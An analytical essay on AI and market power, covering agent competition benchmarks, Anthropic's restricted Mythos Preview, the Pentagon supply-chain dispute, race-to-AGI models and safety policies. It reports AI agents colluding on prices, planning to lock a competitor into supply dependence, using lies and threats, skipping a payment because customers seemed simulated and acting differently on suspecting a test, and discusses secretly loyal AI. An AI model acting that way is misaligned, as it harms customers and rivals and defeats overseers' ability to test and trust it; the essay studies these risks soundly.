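The rival would be tempted to charge 69 and take all the customers, as Sol did with its $2.14 bottles. But if the leader responds with a price war, the market price goes back to 60. The leader then earns only 40 less than under the agreement, while the rival loses everything it was earning. A leader's threat is therefore easier to believe than a threat from an equal, who would have as much to lose as the rival.

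The rival is weaker still if it can't buy elsewhere. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes reasoning from June 2026 in which Claude Fable 5 planned to supply a competitor at a profit while "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". If the competitor let its other suppliers go, Fable could raise the wholesale price. The street would still have two machines, but neither would be independent of Fable, so the competitor's machine would no longer hold down Fable's own prices.

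### Better models that earn less

Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable model on general sale, made little money from its schemes. It was the only model to start a price agreement in that round's five Arena games, but it finished behind both Opus 4.8, which accepted such offers, and GPT-5.5, which never did.

In other business simulations by Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it is only weak evidence that the models differ. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude. But its emails were more than twice as likely to be about coordinating.

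The model's reasoning suggests that it was aware of what it was doing. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered presenting a price agreement as market stabilisation. It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoided actions that others could easily detect rather than those that would do the most harm. If agents in real markets did the same, buyers who can't judge what they get would be most at risk.

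Misconduct may be profitable. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than its predecessors and also performed worse. But the models differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't show what a given model would have earned if it had behaved better.

General ability also predicts earnings poorly in this test. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on Epoch AI's capabilities index but ranked twelfth on Vending-Bench 2, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 新智元. Andon Labs said that the model recognized that it was being tested and recalled the paper describing the test. The model suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that its trading partners were fake. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and haggled weakly.

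Such suspicion makes the scores harder to interpret. A model that thinks its customers are imaginary may treat them worse than it would treat real ones, or it may behave unusually well because it expects someone to be checking. In one run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, doesn't think this excuses the models. He argues that people can usually tell a game from real life, but that nobody has shown that models can.

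A 2026 study of supply-chain bargaining found a similar mismatch between ability and earnings. A model's developer was a better predictor of its gains than its capability rank. This may be because developers train their models to different standards of politeness, honesty and persistence, and a model that concedes early will lose money however good it is at mathematics. Project Deal partly avoided this problem by comparing two models from the same developer.

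The lead that matters for market discipline is therefore a lead at the specific task. A developer can be well ahead on coding and research while its agents bargain no better than anyone else's. This is only limited reassurance, because a developer that is far ahead could choose to train its model to bargain better, which is probably much easier than catching up in general ability.

Even when a better agent earns more, its user may not keep all of the difference. GPT-6 Astra earned an average of $15,515 in the single-player test, $1,087 more than GPT-6 Sol. But running the machine for a year cost $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with Sol, so $706 of the extra earnings went to OpenAI. A developer with no close rival could charge even more, up to the full amount its agent earns above the next-best agent.

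### What the agent is told to do

Vending-Bench 2 instructs the model to maximise its bank balance and tells it that nothing else will count. A model that refuses to give a refund is arguably following those instructions, so the results may reflect the instructions as much as the model.

In another 2026 study, language models sold credence goods. They often charged far less than human sellers had in similar experiments, and how much they cheated depended on the goal they had been given.

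As in the earlier garage example, low prices don't much help buyers who can't judge the work. A buyer would have to know what goal the seller's agent was given, which is harder to find out than the price. Liability worked best in the human experiments and could help here too, because an owner who has to pay for bad repairs has a reason to give the agent a better goal.

If an agent's goal affects its behaviour this much, a very capable agent need not exploit weaker ones. Its owner could tell it to offer everyone a fair deal. But an owner whose customers have nowhere else to go loses little by telling it to maximise profit, so owners have less commercial reason to choose fairness as their lead over rivals grows.

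### Pricing software that reacts faster

An agent can also be ahead in speed alone. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) studied online retailers that sold the same allergy medicines. Some could change their prices every hour, while others could do so only once a week. Brown and MacKay showed that this difference in speed can raise prices without any agreement between the retailers.

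Suppose two shops sell similar products at a cost of 16 per unit. Each shop's sales are 100 minus three times its own price, plus twice the other shop's price. If both set their weekly prices at the same time, each does best to charge 37. Now suppose one shop gets software that responds as soon as the other has set its price.

| | Slower shop's price | Faster shop's price | Slower shop's profit | Faster shop's profit |
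|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at the same moment | 37 | 37 | 1,323 | 1,323 |
| One shop responds to the other | 40 | 38 | 1,344 | 1,452 |

The slower shop used to win customers by cutting its price. It now knows that the faster shop will respond to any cut before many customers have switched, so a cut gains it less. It raises its price to 40, and the faster shop's best response is 38. Both earn more, though most of the gain goes to the faster shop. Customers pay more at either shop, even though the one with the better software is cheaper.

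The faster retailers charged less for the same medicines, which fits this pattern but could also have other causes, such as lower costs. Brown and MacKay fitted their model to the data and estimated that the pricing technology had raised average prices by about 5%.

Unlike the Arena cartels, this effect comes from inequality between the sellers. If neither shop could react first, both would go back to charging 37. American antitrust law offers little protection, because the shops haven't agreed on anything and buying better software is a lawful way to get ahead.

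Changing prices faster helps only up to a point. Software that responds within an hour has nearly the whole week left to sell at its new price, so responding within a second would add almost nothing. An agent that thinks a thousand times faster than its competitors therefore wouldn't gain a thousand times as much from quick price changes, although its speed might help in other ways, such as finding better suppliers.

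### Gaps that nobody has tested

None of these tests puts an agent against far weaker rivals. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 belonged to the same generation of models. In the Arena, the widest gap was in July, when Kimi K3 finished with less than half as much money as either of its competitors. Even Kimi ended the year with about six times its starting balance, so it was a working business that the others had to take into account. Brown and MacKay's slow retailers were large companies that knew what their competitors' software could do.

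The tests show that an agent can lose money to a slightly better bargainer without noticing, and that agents will use lies, threats and control over supplies if nothing stops them. They don't show how either result changes as the gap between agents grows. A much stronger agent might take more from each deal, or it might find that weak agents have little left to take. It might also stop forming cartels because its rivals no longer affect its price.

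Andon Labs could already test how a much stronger agent treats weaker rivals, because its models' results differ widely enough. Grok 4.3 started its year alone with $500 and ended with an average of $35, while GPT-6 Astra made more than $15,000. If Astra competed with several copies of Grok 4.3 on the same street, the copies might well go bankrupt within months. The most informative result would be whether Astra changed its price for a bottle of water after the last copy closed.

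## What a developer with a decisive AI lead would face

A developer with a decisive lead in AI might not need customers, unlike an agent that runs a vending machine, which needs them even after its last rival has gone bankrupt. The developer could keep its best model to itself and use it to do research, trade on financial markets or design weapons. The restraints on such a developer depend on what it still needs from other people.

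### What each party can refuse

Customers can refuse to pay, so if the developer sells its best model, the next-best offer limits how badly the developer can treat them, as in any other market. Their leverage also depends on how much revenue the developer needs.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and monthly bills of $60 million, and each chip earns $1,000 a month when it serves customers. The developer has to use 60,000 chips for customers, which leaves 40,000 for research. If a wider lead lets it charge twice as much, it can cover its bills with 30,000 chips and has 70,000 left for research. It then needs its customers less and probably improves faster.

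If the developer keeps its best model to itself, customers can refuse to buy only its older ones. Rivals' models are closer in quality to those, so the developer earns less from them, but it needs this income only until the unreleased model can earn money in some other way. Rivals can't take customers from a model that isn't on sale, but they can still outbid the developer for chips and researchers, and one of them might catch up.

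Suppliers have more leverage over such a developer because it needs computing power whether or not it sells anything. A cloud company that rents out chips can switch them off in a day, whereas a company that sold them can only refuse the next order. Grogan describes Anthropic as dependent on Amazon and Google for computing power, and OpenAI as dependent on Microsoft. However, a supplier in a strong position will mostly charge more, and has little reason to ask how the developer treats anyone else unless the law makes the supplier responsible for it.

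These cloud companies are also investors. Grogan argues that an ordinary investor would press a developer to spend less on computing, but that this pressure disappears when the investor sells the computing. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, according to aicentral. An owner with that stake bears 27 cents of every dollar the developer wastes on computing. If the owner also sold that computing at a profit of 40 cents per dollar, it would gain 13 cents overall. It would lose money if its profit margin were smaller than its stake, so the pressure doesn't always disappear.

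Other investors have leverage as long as the developer needs new money, as Anthropic evidently did when it raised $30 billion in February 2026. But investors want profits, and shareholders benefit when a leader overcharges its customers. They would object if the managers stopped working for them (Hanson's management coup), but they would object much less if the managers exploited everyone else.

Employees can leave, and they have more leverage if a close rival would hire them. They can also speak out. In February 2026, many OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting limits that Anthropic, a competitor, wanted on military use of its models, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*. Once AI does most of the research, a developer will lose less when researchers quit. Employees would still know about unannounced models, so they might be the only people able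 to warn anyone.

Governments can tax, regulate, prosecute and, in the end, use force. They can do this even if they have no other supplier, but they need to know what the developer is doing and be able to act without its help.

A developer that keeps its best model to itself is therefore subject to market discipline only through what it has to buy, mainly chips, electricity, skilled work and capital. Even that discipline weakens if the model can do the skilled work and earn the capital.

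### The model Anthropic didn't put on sale

In 2026, Anthropic first kept a model, Mythos Preview, for itself and then sold it to a few chosen customers. Its staff began using an early version on 24 February. In the system card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says it was worried enough to hold its first 24-hour internal review before staff could use the model. Customers could not have asked for this review because they didn't know the model existed.

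On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would offer Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for defensive security work. Without human help, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic reasoned that this ability would be as useful to attackers as to defenders, and wanted to give defenders a head start. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Mythos* that selling the model openly would have given attackers a way into nearly all the world's software, and that Anthropic could in theory have used the flaws itself.

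Anthropic named Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among its partners, but not rival developers such as OpenAI, most businesses or the public. These four companies maintain software that billions of people use, which is reason enough to include them. They also supply AI developers with chips and computing power, so the companies best able to put pressure on Anthropic were among the first to get its best model.

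Rivals caught up quickly. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) expected similar abilities to spread soon (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). A month later, OpenAI offered vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.5. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), recent tests suggested that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, and one source said the less restricted version was roughly equal to Mythos Preview.

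AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, also found that both models were well above its earlier trends. In February it had estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. The finding makes it unlikely that OpenAI had merely matched an ordinary model, but it doesn't show which of the two models was better.

Anthropic was ahead for about ten weeks, counting from the first internal use, and outsiders knew about it for only the last four weeks. It invited about 150 more organisations to its Claude Mythos preview in June, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, and put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June.

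Holding back a model protects people only while nobody else sells an equally dangerous one. Once a rival does, attackers can go to the rival, and the first developer loses sales without making anyone safer. So Anthropic's caution could be useful only as long as its lead lasted. OpenAI also gave its less restricted version only to vetted users, so close competition didn't immediately lead to open sale.

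Neither the market nor its own safety policy forced Anthropic to be careful here. According to the system card, the policy didn't require the restriction. A less scrupulous company could have used the same ten weeks very differently, and its customers would have had no way to object.

### When the Pentagon changed suppliers

In the same months, the US government tried to make Anthropic change its terms. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either but wouldn't accept any limits beyond those set by law.

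On 23 February, xAI agreed to let the military use its model Grok in classified systems for all lawful uses. The next day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the same terms. Anthropic refused. The government announced that it would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never applied to an American company, and President Trump told all federal departments to stop using Claude, with six months to phase it out. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal for classified systems.

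OpenAI's terms were surprisingly similar to the ones the Pentagon had rejected. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) reports Sam Altman's claim that the agreement reflected OpenAI's ban on domestic mass surveillance and its requirement of human responsibility for the use of force. But the agreement also allowed use for "any lawful purpose". Kahn suggests that it may have restated limits already in American law and military policy, whereas Anthropic wanted limits of its own in the contract.

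Suppose the Pentagon valued Claude at 100 without restrictions on its use, Claude with Anthropic's restrictions at 85, and OpenAI's model at 95. It would do better to switch to OpenAI. If the best alternative were worth only 60, it would do better to accept Anthropic's restrictions. A lead that large lets a developer impose its terms on customers, whether by overcharging a small business or by refusing to help an army with surveillance.

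The Pentagon's threat to leave was credible in February largely because near-equal suppliers existed. It had already signed with one and signed with another the same day. Switching was still difficult, as the six-month phase-out shows. In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), one defence official said talks with Anthropic had continued only because "these guys are that good".

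But a credible threat doesn't always work. Kahn puts Anthropic's expected revenue for the year at $18 billion or more, and the whole contract was worth about 1% of that. The designation could do far more damage. Hegseth claimed no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, which might have forced Amazon, Google and Nvidia to sell their stakes. Peter Harrell, a former national security official, replied that the law covered only work on Pentagon contracts. Even so, the government's strongest leverage came from its power over Anthropic's customers, suppliers and investors, which it would have had even without a substitute for Claude.

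Mythos Preview then changed the government's position. By mid-April, the White House was discussing access to it for civilian agencies, and the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was already using it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). At the end of the month, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) quoted a source as saying that the White House was looking for a way to "save face and bring em back in". OpenAI had not yet offered its special cyber version then.

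Agencies such as the Department of Energy had no quarrel with Anthropic over weapons and wanted the model to protect power grids. The Pentagon didn't back down, and it was buying the model to find flaws in software, which wasn't what the February dispute was about. The case is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that a customer's threat to leave loses force as a developer's lead widens.

The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the courts disagreed about whether it could. In August a California judge found one designation to be unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. That ruling lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its own work and from work its contractors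 do for it, but not from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The dispute was still open in late November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

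The appeals court's reasoning would apply to other developers too. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it, and didn't require any sign of malice. OpenAI also trains its own models, and it said its agreement leaves it full discretion over its safety measures. The Pentagon had found another supplier, but by the court's reasoning that supplier could manipulate its model as well.

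### Relying on Claude for protection from Claude

Ajeya Cotra argues on Planned Obsolescence that a whole society could end up in this position. Defenders already need AI to find software flaws as fast as attackers with AI can. Auditors may come to need it to detect automated fraud, and the police and the military may need it to counter intelligent drones. This dependence is tolerable while several companies sell AI of about the same quality, because one company's AI can guard against another's.

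Once AI does much of the research, however, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in capability. Other AIs might then be unable to defend against the leader's. The police and the military would depend on one company, and if its AI was secretly loyal to the company or its chief executive, they would in effect be relying on double agents. Or the company could keep the AI to itself and develop weapons that threatened even the American military.

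The leader's bargaining position would be unusually strong. Suppose a bank expects to lose $1 million a year to hackers whichever security software it buys. Then hackers get much better AI, and the bank expects to lose $8 million a year with the second-best software but still only $1 million with the best. The bank will pay up to $7 million a year more for the best software than for the second-best, even though the best leaves it no safer than before. Like the law firm's research software, the second-best security software has lost value without getting any worse.

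Cotra considers keeping several companies evenly matched, but thinks this would be hard to arrange and would leave them less time for safety. She prefers requiring developers to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside party would need to verify that developers complied with both rules.

In principle, a duty to sell would make a developer that keeps its best model to itself depend on customers again. But the rule would need to limit the price, or the developer could comply by charging more than anyone would pay. It would also need an exception for dangerous models. Without one, the rule would have forced Anthropic in February 2026 to choose between not using Mythos Preview and selling it to anyone, including hackers. Requiring sale only to the government and vetted buyers might be a workable compromise, though someone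 would have to decide which buyers qualify.

Training models to obey the law is more effective against a hidden loyalty. If a chief executive ordered the company's AI to sabotage a government computer, for example, the AI would refuse. The training wouldn't stop the company from charging monopoly prices, which are legal in America, and it leaves open who decides what the law permits. The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing over uses that might have been lawful. A government that could change the law, or interpret it as it liked, would gain power over a model trained this way.

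Verification is probably the hardest part, because inspectors would have to detect a secret loyalty in an AI more capable than any they could use to examine it. They would have a better chance if they monitored training from the start, since a finished model may behave well whenever a situation looks like a test.

Grogan suggests that governments use open-weight models instead, because no company can withdraw a model that the government runs on its own computers. This would have protected the Pentagon from a supplier that changed its mind. But it wouldn't help much against a leader's AI if the open model was far weaker, and the best open-weight models were already about four months behind in 2026.

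### Growing larger than everyone else combined

A leader might come to dominate without attacking anyone or breaking a contract. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argued in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025) that this could happen if AI makes economic growth accelerate.

If two otherwise identical economies both grow by 3% a year and one is a year ahead, the leader will always be 3% larger and produce just under 51% of their combined output. Suppose instead that growth accelerates, so that the leader's output doubles in eight years, then in four, then in two, and so on, and the follower takes the same path a year later.

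| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.94 | 52% |
| 12 | 4 | 3.2 | 56% |
| 14 | 8 | 5.3 | 60% |
| 15 | 16 | 8 | 67% |
| 15.5 | 32 | 10.7 | 75% |
| 15.75 | 64 | 12.8 | 83% |

While growth is accelerating, the leader can pull further ahead even if the follower makes no mistakes and the leader takes nothing from it. The acceleration has to end when energy, land or materials run short, and the follower could then catch up. But the leader may keep its share if it has already bought or claimed most of those resources.

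Davidson's question is about countries. A company would find it harder to outgrow everyone else, because it is subject to a government that can tax its profits or take over its data centres. It would need that government's support, or to become too strong or too useful for the government to stop.

One reply is that the weaker side still gains from trade. In the table, the follower ends up more than thirteen times as rich as it started. Even an economy that is worse at producing everything can gain from trade. Suppose a day's work produces either ten tonnes of wheat or one machine in the weaker country, and either 100 tonnes or 100 machines in the leading one. To make a machine, the weaker country gives up ten tonnes of wheat, while the leader gives up only one. Both gain if the weaker country gives the leader between one and ten tonnes of wheat for each machine.

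With no other seller of machines, the leader can charge almost ten tonnes, so the weaker country gains very little. But the weaker country can't end up worse off than without trade, as long as it keeps its fields. This argument depends on the leader respecting property and contracts. A leader that didn't could take the fields for solar panels. Even a leader that paid for everything might bid up the price of land and energy, which would help people who own some and hurt people who have only their labour to sell.

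Another reply is that rivals can shorten the lead by copying the leader. If copying reduced the follower's delay from a year to about five weeks, the leader's share in the last row of the table would be 58% instead of 83%. Copying doesn't depend on the leader's good behaviour, and some forms of it, such as theft, depend on other people not respecting the leader's property. But it works only if the leader can't stop it, and a developer that keeps its best model to itself is harder to copy.

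States can also use force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would sabotage any country's attempt to dominate through AI, escalating from covert cyberattacks on its training runs to strikes on its data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If each state expects sabotage, none has much to gain from trying to dominate.

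This argument holds only if rivals notice in time and are willing to act, though it doesn't depend on the leader respecting anything. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Force also works only until the leader can defend its data centres or disable its rivals' weapons. At the growth rates in the table, the leader's share rises from 67% to 83% in nine months, which leaves rivals little time to agree on a response.

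In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that winning an AI race would allow complete domination, but they count preventive war among the dangers of racing. If states believe that the first to build a very capable AI will rule the others, they have a reason to attack even if they are wrong.

### Why close rivals may take more risks

A large lead makes disaster less likely in a well-known model of an AI race, although the discussion so far makes such a lead look dangerous. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman developed the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016).

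Several teams compete to build a powerful AI first. Each chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI won't cause a disaster. Safety takes effort away from development, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if anyone causes one. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − e, where e, called enmity, measures how much the team minds losing.

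Suppose the leading team is ahead by Δ and everyone knows it. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. It would then get about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. The second team has no reason to overtake as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader can choose any safety level up to that limit and still win.

| Leader's lead | Chance of disaster if e = 1 | Chance of disaster if e = 0.5 |
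|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

In the model, competition between equally capable teams removes all safety. Each team cuts its precautions to get ahead of the other, just as two equal sellers undercut each other until their price falls to cost. The model also has the awkward result that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities.

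The percentages aren't forecasts, since the model defines zero safety as certain disaster. A bigger limitation is that disaster in the model hurts the winning team as much as everyone else, so the team uses its whole lead for safety. A real company might bear only part of the harm and use its lead to earn higher profits or work less hard. The model also counts any safe win as a success, even if the winner then behaves like the company in Cotra's scenario.

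Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how supporters of racing see the choice. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing is then better whatever the other side does. But if racing is so risky that racing alone is worth only 2.5, each side prefers to hold back when it expects the other to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that racing might make sense against an opponent certain to race, but that this certainty is implausible and that cooperation can change what the opponent does.

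### A safety policy that depends on the lead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. It dropped this pledge in the February 2026 version and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

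A company might want this condition because pausing with only a small lead could let a less careful rival win. But with the condition, the promise doesn't apply when rivals are level, which is when the race model predicts the most danger.

The condition would rarely have applied so far, because since GPT-4 the lead has typically changed hands within weeks. It is also hard to check, because Anthropic would have to compare its models with rivals' unreleased ones, which it can't see. A company that doesn't want to pause also has an incentive to conclude that its rivals are close behind.

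The closest example so far of a developer with a decisive lead is Anthropic with Mythos Preview. Anthropic described the model as a larger jump in capability than most previous releases, and no other developer had announced an equal. But the company judged catastrophic risks to be low, so it didn't face the question of whether to pause. It restricted sales and kept using the model internally. In the system card, Anthropic also called it alarming that the world seems to be heading for superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry. A single company can't create industry-wide mechanisms through its own policy, however large its lead.

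### Having both

Pressure from rivals conflicts with safety when the law lets developers win by being less careful. If the law in the race model required a safety level of at least 0.8, two evenly matched teams would face a 20% chance of disaster instead of certain disaster, and they could still compete on everything else. Airlines compete on fares but not on how rarely they inspect their engines, because regulators set minimum inspection standards for all of them. A minimum safety standard for AI would have to cover models that developers use only internally, and no government could impose it on developers abroad without an international agreement.

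Lower enmity also allows more safety. With a lead of 0.1, reducing e from 1 to 0.2 raises the possible safety level from 0.1 to 0.5. Losing would matter less to developers if they owned shares in each other or had agreed to share the winnings. But firms that share profits also have less reason to undercut each other's prices, so customers would pay for some of the added safety through higher prices.

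Liability avoids that trade-off, because it makes carelessness expensive without making the rivals less eager to win customers. It works for ordinary accidents, such as a model deleting a company's records, but does little to prevent a disaster larger than the developer could pay for. A company worth $400 billion loses the same amount whether it causes $1 trillion of damage or $10 trillion. For those risks, a government would have to inspect the model before the developer used it, and its inspectors would have to understand the model without relying on that developer's AI.
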